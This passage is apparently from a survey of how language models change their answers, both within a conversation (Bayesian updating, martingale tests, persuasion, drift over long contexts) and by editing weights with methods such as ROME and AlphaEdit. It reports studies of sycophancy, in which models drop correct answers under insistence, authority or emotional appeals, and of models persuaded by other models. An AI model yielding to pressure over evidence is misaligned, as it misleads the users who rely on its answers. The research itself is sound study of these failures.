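Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a larger model, though later studies test parts of it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edits models with 7 and 8 billion weights and tests them on negated sentences. For instance, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The study calls the apparent success of editing illusory. *Behemoth* (2026) again uses small models and entirely artificial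 data, and finds that slight changes to the data or the training settings can greatly alter what an edit does, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures from any one such experiment.

Using a larger model may not prevent an update from damaging facts it should leave unchanged. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that some correct answers became wrong even when five links separated them from the updated fact, and that this long-range damage was more persistent in the larger models.

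## How models hold or change a position within a conversation

Suppose a user asks a language model who directs the Alder Museum, and it answers "Ruth Okafor". Ten messages later it answers "Daniel Lindqvist". The user may have pasted in the trustees' announcement of Lindqvist's appointment, which is evidence. The user may only have kept asking "Are you sure?", which is social pressure. Or a long report on gallery lighting, which is irrelevant to the question, may have changed the model's answer. "Lindqvist" is correct in all three cases, but only the announcement gave the model a good reason to say it.

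Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Write $L$ for Lindqvist's being director, $O$ for Okafor's being director and $E$ for whatever the model has just read. Then

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid O)}.$$

Suppose the model's credence is 0.01 in Lindqvist and 0.99 in Okafor. If the announcement is 500 times as likely to exist if Lindqvist is director as if Okafor is, the odds rise from 1:99 to 500:99, and the credence in Lindqvist becomes 0.83. A model that started at 0.2 would reach 0.99. How far a model should move therefore depends on its earlier confidence and on how reliable the document is.

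A user's unsupported claim is weak evidence. If users are three times as likely to name Lindqvist when he is director as when he isn't, the claim raises a credence of 0.01 only to 0.03, and repeating it adds almost nothing. If a user asks "Are you sure?" equally often after right and wrong answers, the question isn't evidence either way, and the credence should not change. The report on lighting should also leave the credence unchanged.

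### When the context contradicts the weights

Researchers study such conflicts by putting a false claim before a question, for example that London is the capital of France. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often kept to the answer they had memorised, according to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026). Later work found that the outcome depends partly on how prominent the subject is in the pretraining text and how certain the claim sounds.

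Du and colleagues tested the wording of the claim in detail. They took 3,462 facts, gave each a false alternative and expressed it in 19 ways. A user might state the claim flatly, attribute it to an encyclopedia or to a brother, say that it might be true, put it as a command ("Remember that..."), or use the tone of an adult talking to a small child. The models then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model followed the context only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. The researchers left out facts that the model got wrong without any prompting, and calculated

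$$\text{context-following rate}=\frac{C}{C+M},$$

where $C$ counts the cases in which the model followed the claim and $M$ those in which it kept its remembered answer.

Across 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, appeals to authority were among the more persuasive ways to present a claim, while hesitant claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive. A sensible listener would respond in roughly the same way. But commands, emotional appeals and a child-directed tone were also unusually persuasive, though they add no evidence for a claim such as "London is the capital of France".

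Claims introduced with "suppose" also worked well, which shows a problem with the measure. Someone asked to suppose that London is the capital, and then asked for the capital, can reasonably say London without having changed her mind. Some of the models may likewise have gone along with the other forms of claim without changing their position.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger prior beliefs. Post-trained models also mostly followed the claims less than their pretrained versions, though Qwen3-8B was a notable exception. However, every claim in the experiment was false, so a model that ignored its context altogether would have got the best possible score, but it would also ignore the trustees' announcement.

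A better test includes true corrections as well as false ones. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, ran such a test with 60 facts on a very small model of half a billion weights. Software around the model stored its answers and a confidence for each. The software accepted a user's correction only if the confidence was below 0.75 or a document supported the correction. For stored answers, it accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones.

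The rule separated the two, but it rejected more than half of the true corrections and let any user overwrite an answer the model held with low confidence. It also needs a good measure of confidence. The probabilities the model gave to its own words were worse than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.41 where chance is 0.5. Checking whether the model gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly scored 0.66.

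### The martingale test

It is hard to say whether one change of mind was rational, because that depends on what else the model believes. Over many changes, though, a Bayesian reasoner has to satisfy a simple condition. The credence she expects to have after seeing some evidence must equal the credence she has now:

$$E[\text{later credence}]=\text{present credence}.$$

In probability theory, a quantity that behaves like this is a martingale.

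Suppose the registrar has heard a rumour that Lindqvist has been appointed, and her credence that it is true is 0.6. She is about to open the museum's newsletter. If the trustees have appointed him, there is a 90% chance that the newsletter names him. If they haven't, there is a 20% chance that it names him anyway, because he might have given a lecture. The overall chance that it names him is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If she sees his name, her credence should rise to 0.54/0.62, about 0.87. If she doesn't, it should fall to 0.06/0.38, about 0.16. The average of these two credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16, or about 0.6, which is where she started. If she expected her credence to average 0.7 after reading the newsletter, she would already have reason to raise it to 0.7.

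*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a version of this condition on models' predictions. A model received 50 flips of a biased coin and then generated more flips itself. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the model's later predictions, averaged over many runs, should match its first one.

When the models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. When they generated 100, more drifted. Small faults can accumulate over a longer run. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each flip has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted even over the shorter run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both drifted on short texts about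 patients' symptoms.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from context is not Bayesian. The models they tested are several generations old, and the test uses long runs of simple data such as coin flips, where a model may be continuing a text rather than estimating the coin's bias. The test does show that a model's predictions can change when its own output is in the context.

This matters more now that many models reason at length before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the condition to written reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, read each stage of a model's reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured a claim. With $b$ for the rating before a step and $\Delta b$ for the change that followed, the researchers fitted

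$$\Delta b=\beta_0+M\,b+\varepsilon$$

across many questions. A Bayesian's changes are unpredictable from where she started, so $M$ should be zero. If $M$ is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues call a positive value belief entrenchment, because the model's reasoning tends to favour whatever it already leaned towards.

The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference had accepted a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely helped, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a special prompt. When two copies of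 a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero, so debate may reduce the problem on forecasting questions.

Random errors in the judge's first rating can't explain the positive scores, because they would push $M$ down. A judge that mistook longer arguments for greater confidence could have pushed it up, although two people who rated a small sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4o. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the score measures a real fault. A score of zero proves little, however, because a model that never changed its mind would also get one. He and colleagues studied only how models react to their own reasoning, so testing how they react to new evidence would need a different experiment.

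### Teaching a model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which they could calculate the ideal response to each piece of evidence. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller's preferences stay the same, and the model has to infer them from the choices.

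If the traveller picks a short, direct and expensive flight, the assistant can't tell whether she dislikes long journeys or changing planes. A Bayesian program assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it after each choice. It started with 624 equally likely sets of preferences. On new flights, its recommendations matched the traveller's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

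Untrained models learned much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Extending the task from five rounds to thirty or prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that these models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. People who tried the task also fell far short of the ideal, improving from 39% to 47%.

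Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on records of the task. In one version of the records, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the share of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
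|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Imitating the program's guesses probably worked better because they showed the models what to conclude from the evidence so far. Nobody could work out the correct answer in the first round from what the assistant had seen, so training on correct answers probably taught the models to be certain without evidence. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and shopping for real products online, though they had not been trained on either task.

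So models of modest size can learn to revise their predictions gradually, and the ability carries over to related tasks. But the simulated travellers always told the truth and revealed only relevant information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way would resist a user who was mistaken or merely insistent.

### Disagreement and persuasion

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it puts agreeing with its user ahead of telling the truth. In the simplest case, the model abandons a correct answer because the user questioned it. A change of answer is harder to judge when the user has given an argument, because a good argument should sometimes change the model's answer.

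Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and requests that one of them would refuse on safety grounds. The models either debated, with each defending one side, or one tried for ten rounds to persuade the other. In separate experiments, models answered survey questions before and after reading long political texts or researching a political subject online. The table gives the share of stated positions that changed.

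| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The other model changed GPT-5's position in 72.7% of cases by offering relevant facts, and in 61 to 66% by appealing to values, social norms, empathy or the views of high-status people. For DeepSeek V3.1, facts were the least effective of the five methods and high-status endorsement was the most effective. If the models had been responding mainly to evidence, facts should have been far more persuasive than the other appeals, so this looks more like a response to pressure than to reasons. But facts alone seldom settle a moral dilemma, and a change in which requests a model will accept isn't obviously a change in what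 it believes. Models might reverse their positions less often on a factual question, such as who directs a museum.

The researchers also tested whether the models acted on their new positions. For example, a model that came to support veganism might still book a table at a non-vegan restaurant. After debates, GPT-5 changed its actions in 40.6% of cases, less often than it changed its stated position. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions in 40.0% of cases, considerably more often than it changed its stated position. In the longer persuasion tests, most changes in stated position came within the first few rounds, while changes in action continued to build up. These differences count against the idea that a single belief guides both what a model says and what it does.

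### Drift over a long context

Models also changed some of their answers after only reading, when nobody was trying to persuade them. Geng and colleagues gave models texts of up to 80,000 words by or about conservative and progressive figures, and asked them 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed the most, on 27.2% of its stated positions. Online research had less effect, probably because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries in the context instead of whole books.

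These percentages count changes in either direction, many of which cancelled out. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its positions after reading the texts, but its net shift was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. Models' answers also vary with small differences in wording, so some of the changes may have had little to do with the texts' arguments.

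Geng and colleagues looked for the cause by removing the sentences most closely related to each question. In a smaller test with ten questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading complete conservative texts, in 83 to 90% with up to 200 of the most relevant sentences blanked out, and in 77 to 90% after reading only the most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that the general tone of a text matters more than any particular information in it. However, either kind of partial text seems to have been enough to change the model's position, so the test doesn't show whether tone or information mattered more in the complete texts. It does show that a model can change its position on gun control after reading a text without the passages most closely related to gun control.

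### Measuring how stable a belief is

Two beliefs can have the same credence but differ in how easily they change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo less secure.

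Their measure starts with every statement $x$ in a subject area that the model does not reject, which includes the ones it has no view on. For a claim $c$ that the model believes, graded stability is

$$\gamma(c)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } P(c\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

where $t$ is the lowest credence at which the model still counts as believing something. If the model doesn't reject 200 other statements, and its credence in the claim stays above $t$ given 176 of them, the claim's stability is 0.88.

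The researchers read these credences from the models' activations with a truth probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. To estimate $P(c\mid x)$, they applied a probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, c". In the test on cities, a typical sentence might be that Surat is in India, given that some other city is in some other country. Most of these paired statements are unrelated, so the measure mostly reflects how stable a belief is when irrelevant text is added.

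They applied it to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A claim's credence accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims also tended to be unusually fragile in different models, although this could come partly from the statements or probes the models shared. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

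To test whether the stability measure predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired claims with similar credences but different stabilities. A model judged each claim true or false, then received three objections written as if by a user who disagreed. After each objection, the researchers recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer had changed. On average, it changed more for the less stable claims in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

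The differences were small, with medians of one to three percentage points, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero. The researchers also counted movement in both directions, so a model could score the same whether its confidence rose or fell under challenge. The result is therefore modest evidence that beliefs unchanged by irrelevant statements also change less under pressure. Dies and colleagues point out that stability isn't always good, because a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable.

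### When the conversation ends

Revision within a conversation can avoid some weaknesses of training. The model needs to read the trustees' announcement only once to give the new director's name, and it can usually also go from the name to the post. The announcement stays in the context, including its date and who issued it, so the model can still work out who was director last year and why its answer has changed. If the user then reports that the announcement was forged, the model has the information it needs to withdraw the new name.

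All of this ends with the context unless software has stored the announcement, as Cochinescu's did with corrections. A model's mistakes end with the context too. A registrar who gave in to an insistent colleague on Monday might still have the wrong name in mind on Tuesday, whereas a model that gave in starts the next conversation unaffected. Software that carries text from one conversation to the next removes that protection, since it can preserve a concession to pressure as easily as a correction based on evidence.

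## Changing single facts by editing weights

A developer has to change a model's weights to make it answer "Lindqvist" in every conversation. Knowledge editing aims to do this more precisely than fine-tuning, by making a small, calculated change to the weights so that the model names the new director but otherwise behaves as before.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts together contain about two-thirds of the model's weights.

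Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward part as a memory that maps keys to values. Write $x$ for the activations at one token. The layer compares $x$ with thousands of stored keys $k_i$, and each key that matches adds its value $v_i$ to the output in proportion to the match:

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \max(0,\ x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

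"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each of 160 randomly chosen keys, and found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token was the actual next token of its key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

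These results support the comparison with a memory, but they don't show that each key-value pair holds one fact. A typical text activated hundreds of keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token for any individual value. The answer "Okafor" would therefore probably come from many keys and values together, most of which also contribute to other answers.

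### Tracing a fact through the network

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that a model uses to recall a fact. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. They then add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, "Seattle", much less likely. Finally, they keep the noise but restore some of the activations from the first run, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

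For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers at the last token of the subject's name brought back 6.6 percentage points, while restoring the attention outputs at the same token brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve the model's information about a subject when the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later carries this information to the position where the model answers.

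If this is right, tracing should show where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the model GPT-J could recall. They compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well on average at every layer they tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact.

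Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. Tracing was still useful on average, because it led Meng and colleagues to the last token of the subject, where edits worked best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that edits at the same token and in the early to middle layers also worked best in masked diffusion models, which don't write from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with those tracing identified but did not match them exactly.

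A successful edit therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the old fact and replaced it. Information about Okafor could remain in other layers, and the edit may outweigh it only on the prompts the researcher tries.

### The smallest change that works

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), Meng and colleagues' editing method, changes one matrix, $W$, the second half of a feed-forward layer. ROME treats the whole matrix as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key here is the full pattern of match strengths at the last token of the subject, "Alder Museum", averaged over several short texts that end in that name.

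The software then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model complete "The director of the Alder Museum is" with "Daniel Lindqvist". It penalises values that change how the model continues "Alder Museum is a", so that the model still describes it as a museum.

Many matrices would send $k$ to $v$. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. Let the columns of $K$ be keys collected from ordinary text, let $C=KK^{\top}$, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia, and let $D$ be the change to $W$. The problem is to minimise

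$$\lVert DK\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Dk=v-Wk.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $DC=\lambda k^{\top}$ for some vector $\lambda$, so $D=\lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. Substituting this into the condition gives $\lambda=(v-Wk)/(k^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, and the new matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially produces itself as its value. To send $k=(1,0)$ to $v=(0,1)$, the output has to change by $(-1,1)$, and

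$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and doesn't change the output for the key $(0,1)$. But a similar key, $(0.8,0.6)$, used to produce $(0.8,0.6)$ and now produces $(0,1.4)$. It receives 80% of the change meant for $(1,0)$ because the dot product of the two keys is 0.8. If $(1,0)$ stands for the Alder Museum and $(0.8,0.6)$ for another museum, the edit also pushes the model towards naming Lindqvist as the other museum's director.

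The matrix $C$ in ROME gives some protection to keys that occur often. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.8,0.6)$ nine times. The same edit then moves the output for $(0.8,0.6)$ only to about $(0.61,0.79)$. However, the output for the rare key $(0,1)$, which the first version did not change, is now about $(1.02,-0.02)$. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep keys separate, but where keys overlap, protecting one can still increase the disturbance to another.

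### Editing many facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to keep them up to date. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, edits many facts together and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Park and Jo, for example, used it to edit 500 facts in a single batch. In simplified form, MEMIT minimises

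$$\lVert DK_1-R\rVert^2+\lVert DK_0\rVert^2,$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $R$ holds the changes their outputs need, and $K_0$ holds keys to protect. It settles for a compromise, so new facts may be slightly off and old ones slightly disturbed.

AlphaEdit, a later method that researchers also use as a comparison for training on documents, protects keys more strictly. It allows only changes for which $DK_0=0$, so the edited layer gives exactly the same output for the protected keys as before. In the two-dimensional example, the edit can still send $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ while protecting $(0.8,0.6)$, but the output for the unprotected key $(0,1)$ moves to about $(1.33,-0.33)$. If $(0,1)$ also needed protection, no edit would be possible. AlphaEdit can only protect keys that are in its sample or close to combinations of the sampled keys.

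### The usual scores

Researchers usually measure whether an edit succeeds, how well it carries over to rewordings, and how specific it is. On CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues assembled, an edit succeeds if the model then gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The rewording score applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt. Specificity is measured on prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is correct, as the share where the model still gives that object the higher probability. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle buildings in Seattle.

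The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these edits.

| Method | Success | Rewording | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method in the study that did well on all three scores. But the success score is lenient, since an edited model could give "Lindqvist" a probability of 2% and "Okafor" 1%, pass the test and still answer with some other name. The scores also don't measure most of what should follow from the new fact. After an edit making medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim is consistent with the edit but not supported by it, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models invent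 such details. The edits are also subject to the reversal curse, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### What should follow from an edit

In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark that uses six criteria to test the consequences of an edit. For example, after an edit that makes Lindqvist the museum's director, a model should draw simple logical conclusions, such as that he works for the museum. It should combine the new fact with what it knows about him, so that it can say where the museum's director grew up. It should also answer questions that identify the museum indirectly, such as who directs the museum that owns a certain painting, and give the same answer when a question uses another name for the museum.

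The remaining two criteria concern what should stay the same after an edit. Changing the model's answer about who directs the museum should not change its answer about the year the museum opened, because the two facts are unrelated. When a relation can have several correct answers, adding one should not remove the others, so a model edited to add a new trustee should still name the existing ones.

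In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 839 RippleEdits changes, in batches of ten, to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They used a single score for the two criteria that involve combining facts. Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO) is their own method.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | JNO |
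|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96.3% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical conclusions | 53.8% | 58.3% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Combining facts | 37.3% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Other names for the subject | 58.2% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 36.1% | 43.5% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Other correct answers kept | 36.1% | 37.6% | 41.4% | 63.8% |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit almost always changed the chosen fact but often got its consequences wrong, even when given related facts to edit along with it. On GPT-J, five existing methods made an average of 62.5% of the related changes they should have made, but they also wrongly changed 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. So edits spread, but not reliably to the right facts. The result is less extreme than in the earlier test against a Bayesian model, but that test used a tiny model and gave the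 editing method no related facts.

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, focuses on questions that take several steps, such as where the museum's director was born. The table's low scores for combining facts may explain why edited models do poorly on such questions. Editing may not be the only cause, because models often fail to combine two facts from their weights even when neither has been edited. A fair test would therefore also measure how often the model could answer such questions before the edit.

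### What an edited model writes

Researchers often check longer answers with a procedure called teacher forcing, which can also make an edit look better than it is. They supply the correct beginning of an answer and then check what the model produces next. A model might begin its own answer with "Ruth", but the test supplies "Daniel" and gives it credit for continuing with "Lindqvist". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) blamed this procedure for much of the gap between the success researchers report and what users would see.

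CounterFact hides a related difficulty with longer answers, because nearly all of its answers are short. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of the 20,877 answers they used were a single token in Llama's tokenizer, whereas a director's full name usually takes more than one.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares editing methods with SCR, a system that leaves the weights alone, looks up stored facts and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The edited models wrote their own answers, and another model judged whether the meaning was right. The table covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. "Consequences" covers questions that depend on the new fact, including ones that reverse it.

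| Method | Edited fact | Rewording | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| ROME, many edits | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| AlphaEdit, many edits | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR, one fact | 85.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| SCR, many facts | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

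The unedited model answered only 15.5% of the unrelated questions correctly, which is the baseline for the other figures. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model not specialised for reasoning. After the whole series of edits, the model gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, but it correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that depended on the new facts.

Ren and colleagues also describe how some edits fail in reasoning models. The edit makes the right next token likely, but as the model reasons, it goes back to the old fact and gives the old answer. Sometimes it invents an explanation to reconcile the old and new facts. An edited model might write "Lindqvist" when asked for a single name, then bring up Okafor's career while reasoning about who approves loans. The single-name answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed its belief about who the director is.

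### Damage from many edits

Each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed, so small disturbances can accumulate. After ten edits with ROME, the reasoning model in Ren and colleagues' experiments had lost an average of 2.7 percentage points on mathematics tests. After 100 edits, its score was close to zero. AlphaEdit hardly affected mathematics scores even after 100 edits.

The success of editing also depends on the model. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Huang and colleagues found that ROME had a success rate of 57% on GPT-J and 62% on Llama 3. MEMIT scored 98% on GPT-J but only 63% on Llama 3, while AlphaEdit stayed above 97% on both. There has therefore been progress on the narrow problem of making many edits, and the early collapses don't affect every later method equally.

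Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why small edits could do so much damage. They represent a layer's activations on $n$ texts as a combination of separate directions. In each direction $j$, the activations have a typical size of $\sigma_j/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_j$ measures their total spread. If an edit shifts an activation by $c_j$ in that direction, the shift relative to the usual signal is

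$$R_j=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_j|}{\sigma_j}.$$

An edit that shifts activations by 0.01 changes them by 1% in a direction where they typically have size 1, but by ten times their normal size in a direction where they typically have size 0.001. In the layers of Llama 3.1 that Ren and colleagues measured, the spread of activations was over a million times larger in the direction where it was largest than in the one where it was smallest. If successive edits push the same way, the relative disturbance in a direction where activations are usually small grows in proportion to the number of edits.

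This doesn't prove that editing must fail, because a weak direction may not matter to any answer and edits need not all push the same way. For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes were associated with worse performance. But as edits accumulate, the changes tend to grow and performance tends to decline, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. For AlphaEdit, Ren and colleagues found no clear relationship. They call their account a hypothesis that others could prove wrong.

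### Predicting and planning the side effects

Overlap between facts seems to predict which answers an edit will disturb. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) took pairs of facts, recorded a model's activations at the last token of each fact's subject, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two activations. For the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ in the earlier example, the cosine is 0.8. They then edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output for the other fact changed.

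Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between an answer's overlap with the edited fact and how much the answer changed was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. An older measure, which compares the gradients for two facts, reached only 0.31 to 0.69. The link between overlap and change agrees with the fine-tuning experiments in which invented places with realistic names disturbed facts about real places. The correlations may be lower in ordinary use because Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of changes. Their measure predicts how much an answer will change but not whether it should. If an edit changes a museum's director, the answer about who approves loans should change too, but the answer about another museum's director should not, and both could overlap with the edited fact.

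JNO, the method from Huang and colleagues, deals with that problem by listing in advance which related facts should change and which should stay the same. It then chooses the new values for all the changing facts together. If two facts have nearly identical keys but need very different values, no small change to the matrix can produce both. For example, if the keys differ by 0.01 and the values by 1, the matrix has to magnify the difference a hundredfold. JNO penalises sets of values that require this, as well as large changes to keys that resemble protected ones. It rejects the edit if the chosen values still wouldn't produce the right answers.

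On Llama 3, JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits. When the researchers had it apply every edit, it changed slightly more of the chosen facts, but its scores on all the other RippleEdits measures fell by about 6 percentage points. A few bad edits may therefore have made many other answers wrong.

JNO scored best on every measure except the edited fact itself, but much of the revising takes place outside the model. Software uses logical rules and a language model to work out the consequences of a change, and JNO then writes them into the weights. In an audit, about 90% of the lists of consequences had no errors. The registrar works out for herself that Lindqvist now signs the loan forms, whereas a model edited with JNO may give the same answer because the software had already derived it.

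### Where editing is still useful

Defenders of editing can fairly object to the comparison with SCR, because reading a new fact in the prompt is easier than recalling it from the weights. SCR also slows every answer, whereas an edited model runs at its original speed and needs no store of documents. Ren and colleagues accept this advantage and say that editing may work under carefully limited conditions. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and larger models might tolerate edits better. Many standard tests also insert false facts, which conflict with other things the model has learned about the subject, and a true update might conflict with fewer of them.

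Editing also remains useful for studying how a model connects facts. Researchers can change one fact and observe which other answers change, though a successful edit doesn't prove where the fact was stored. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple mathematical form of ROME's change can reveal which layers someone has edited, which could help to detect tampering.

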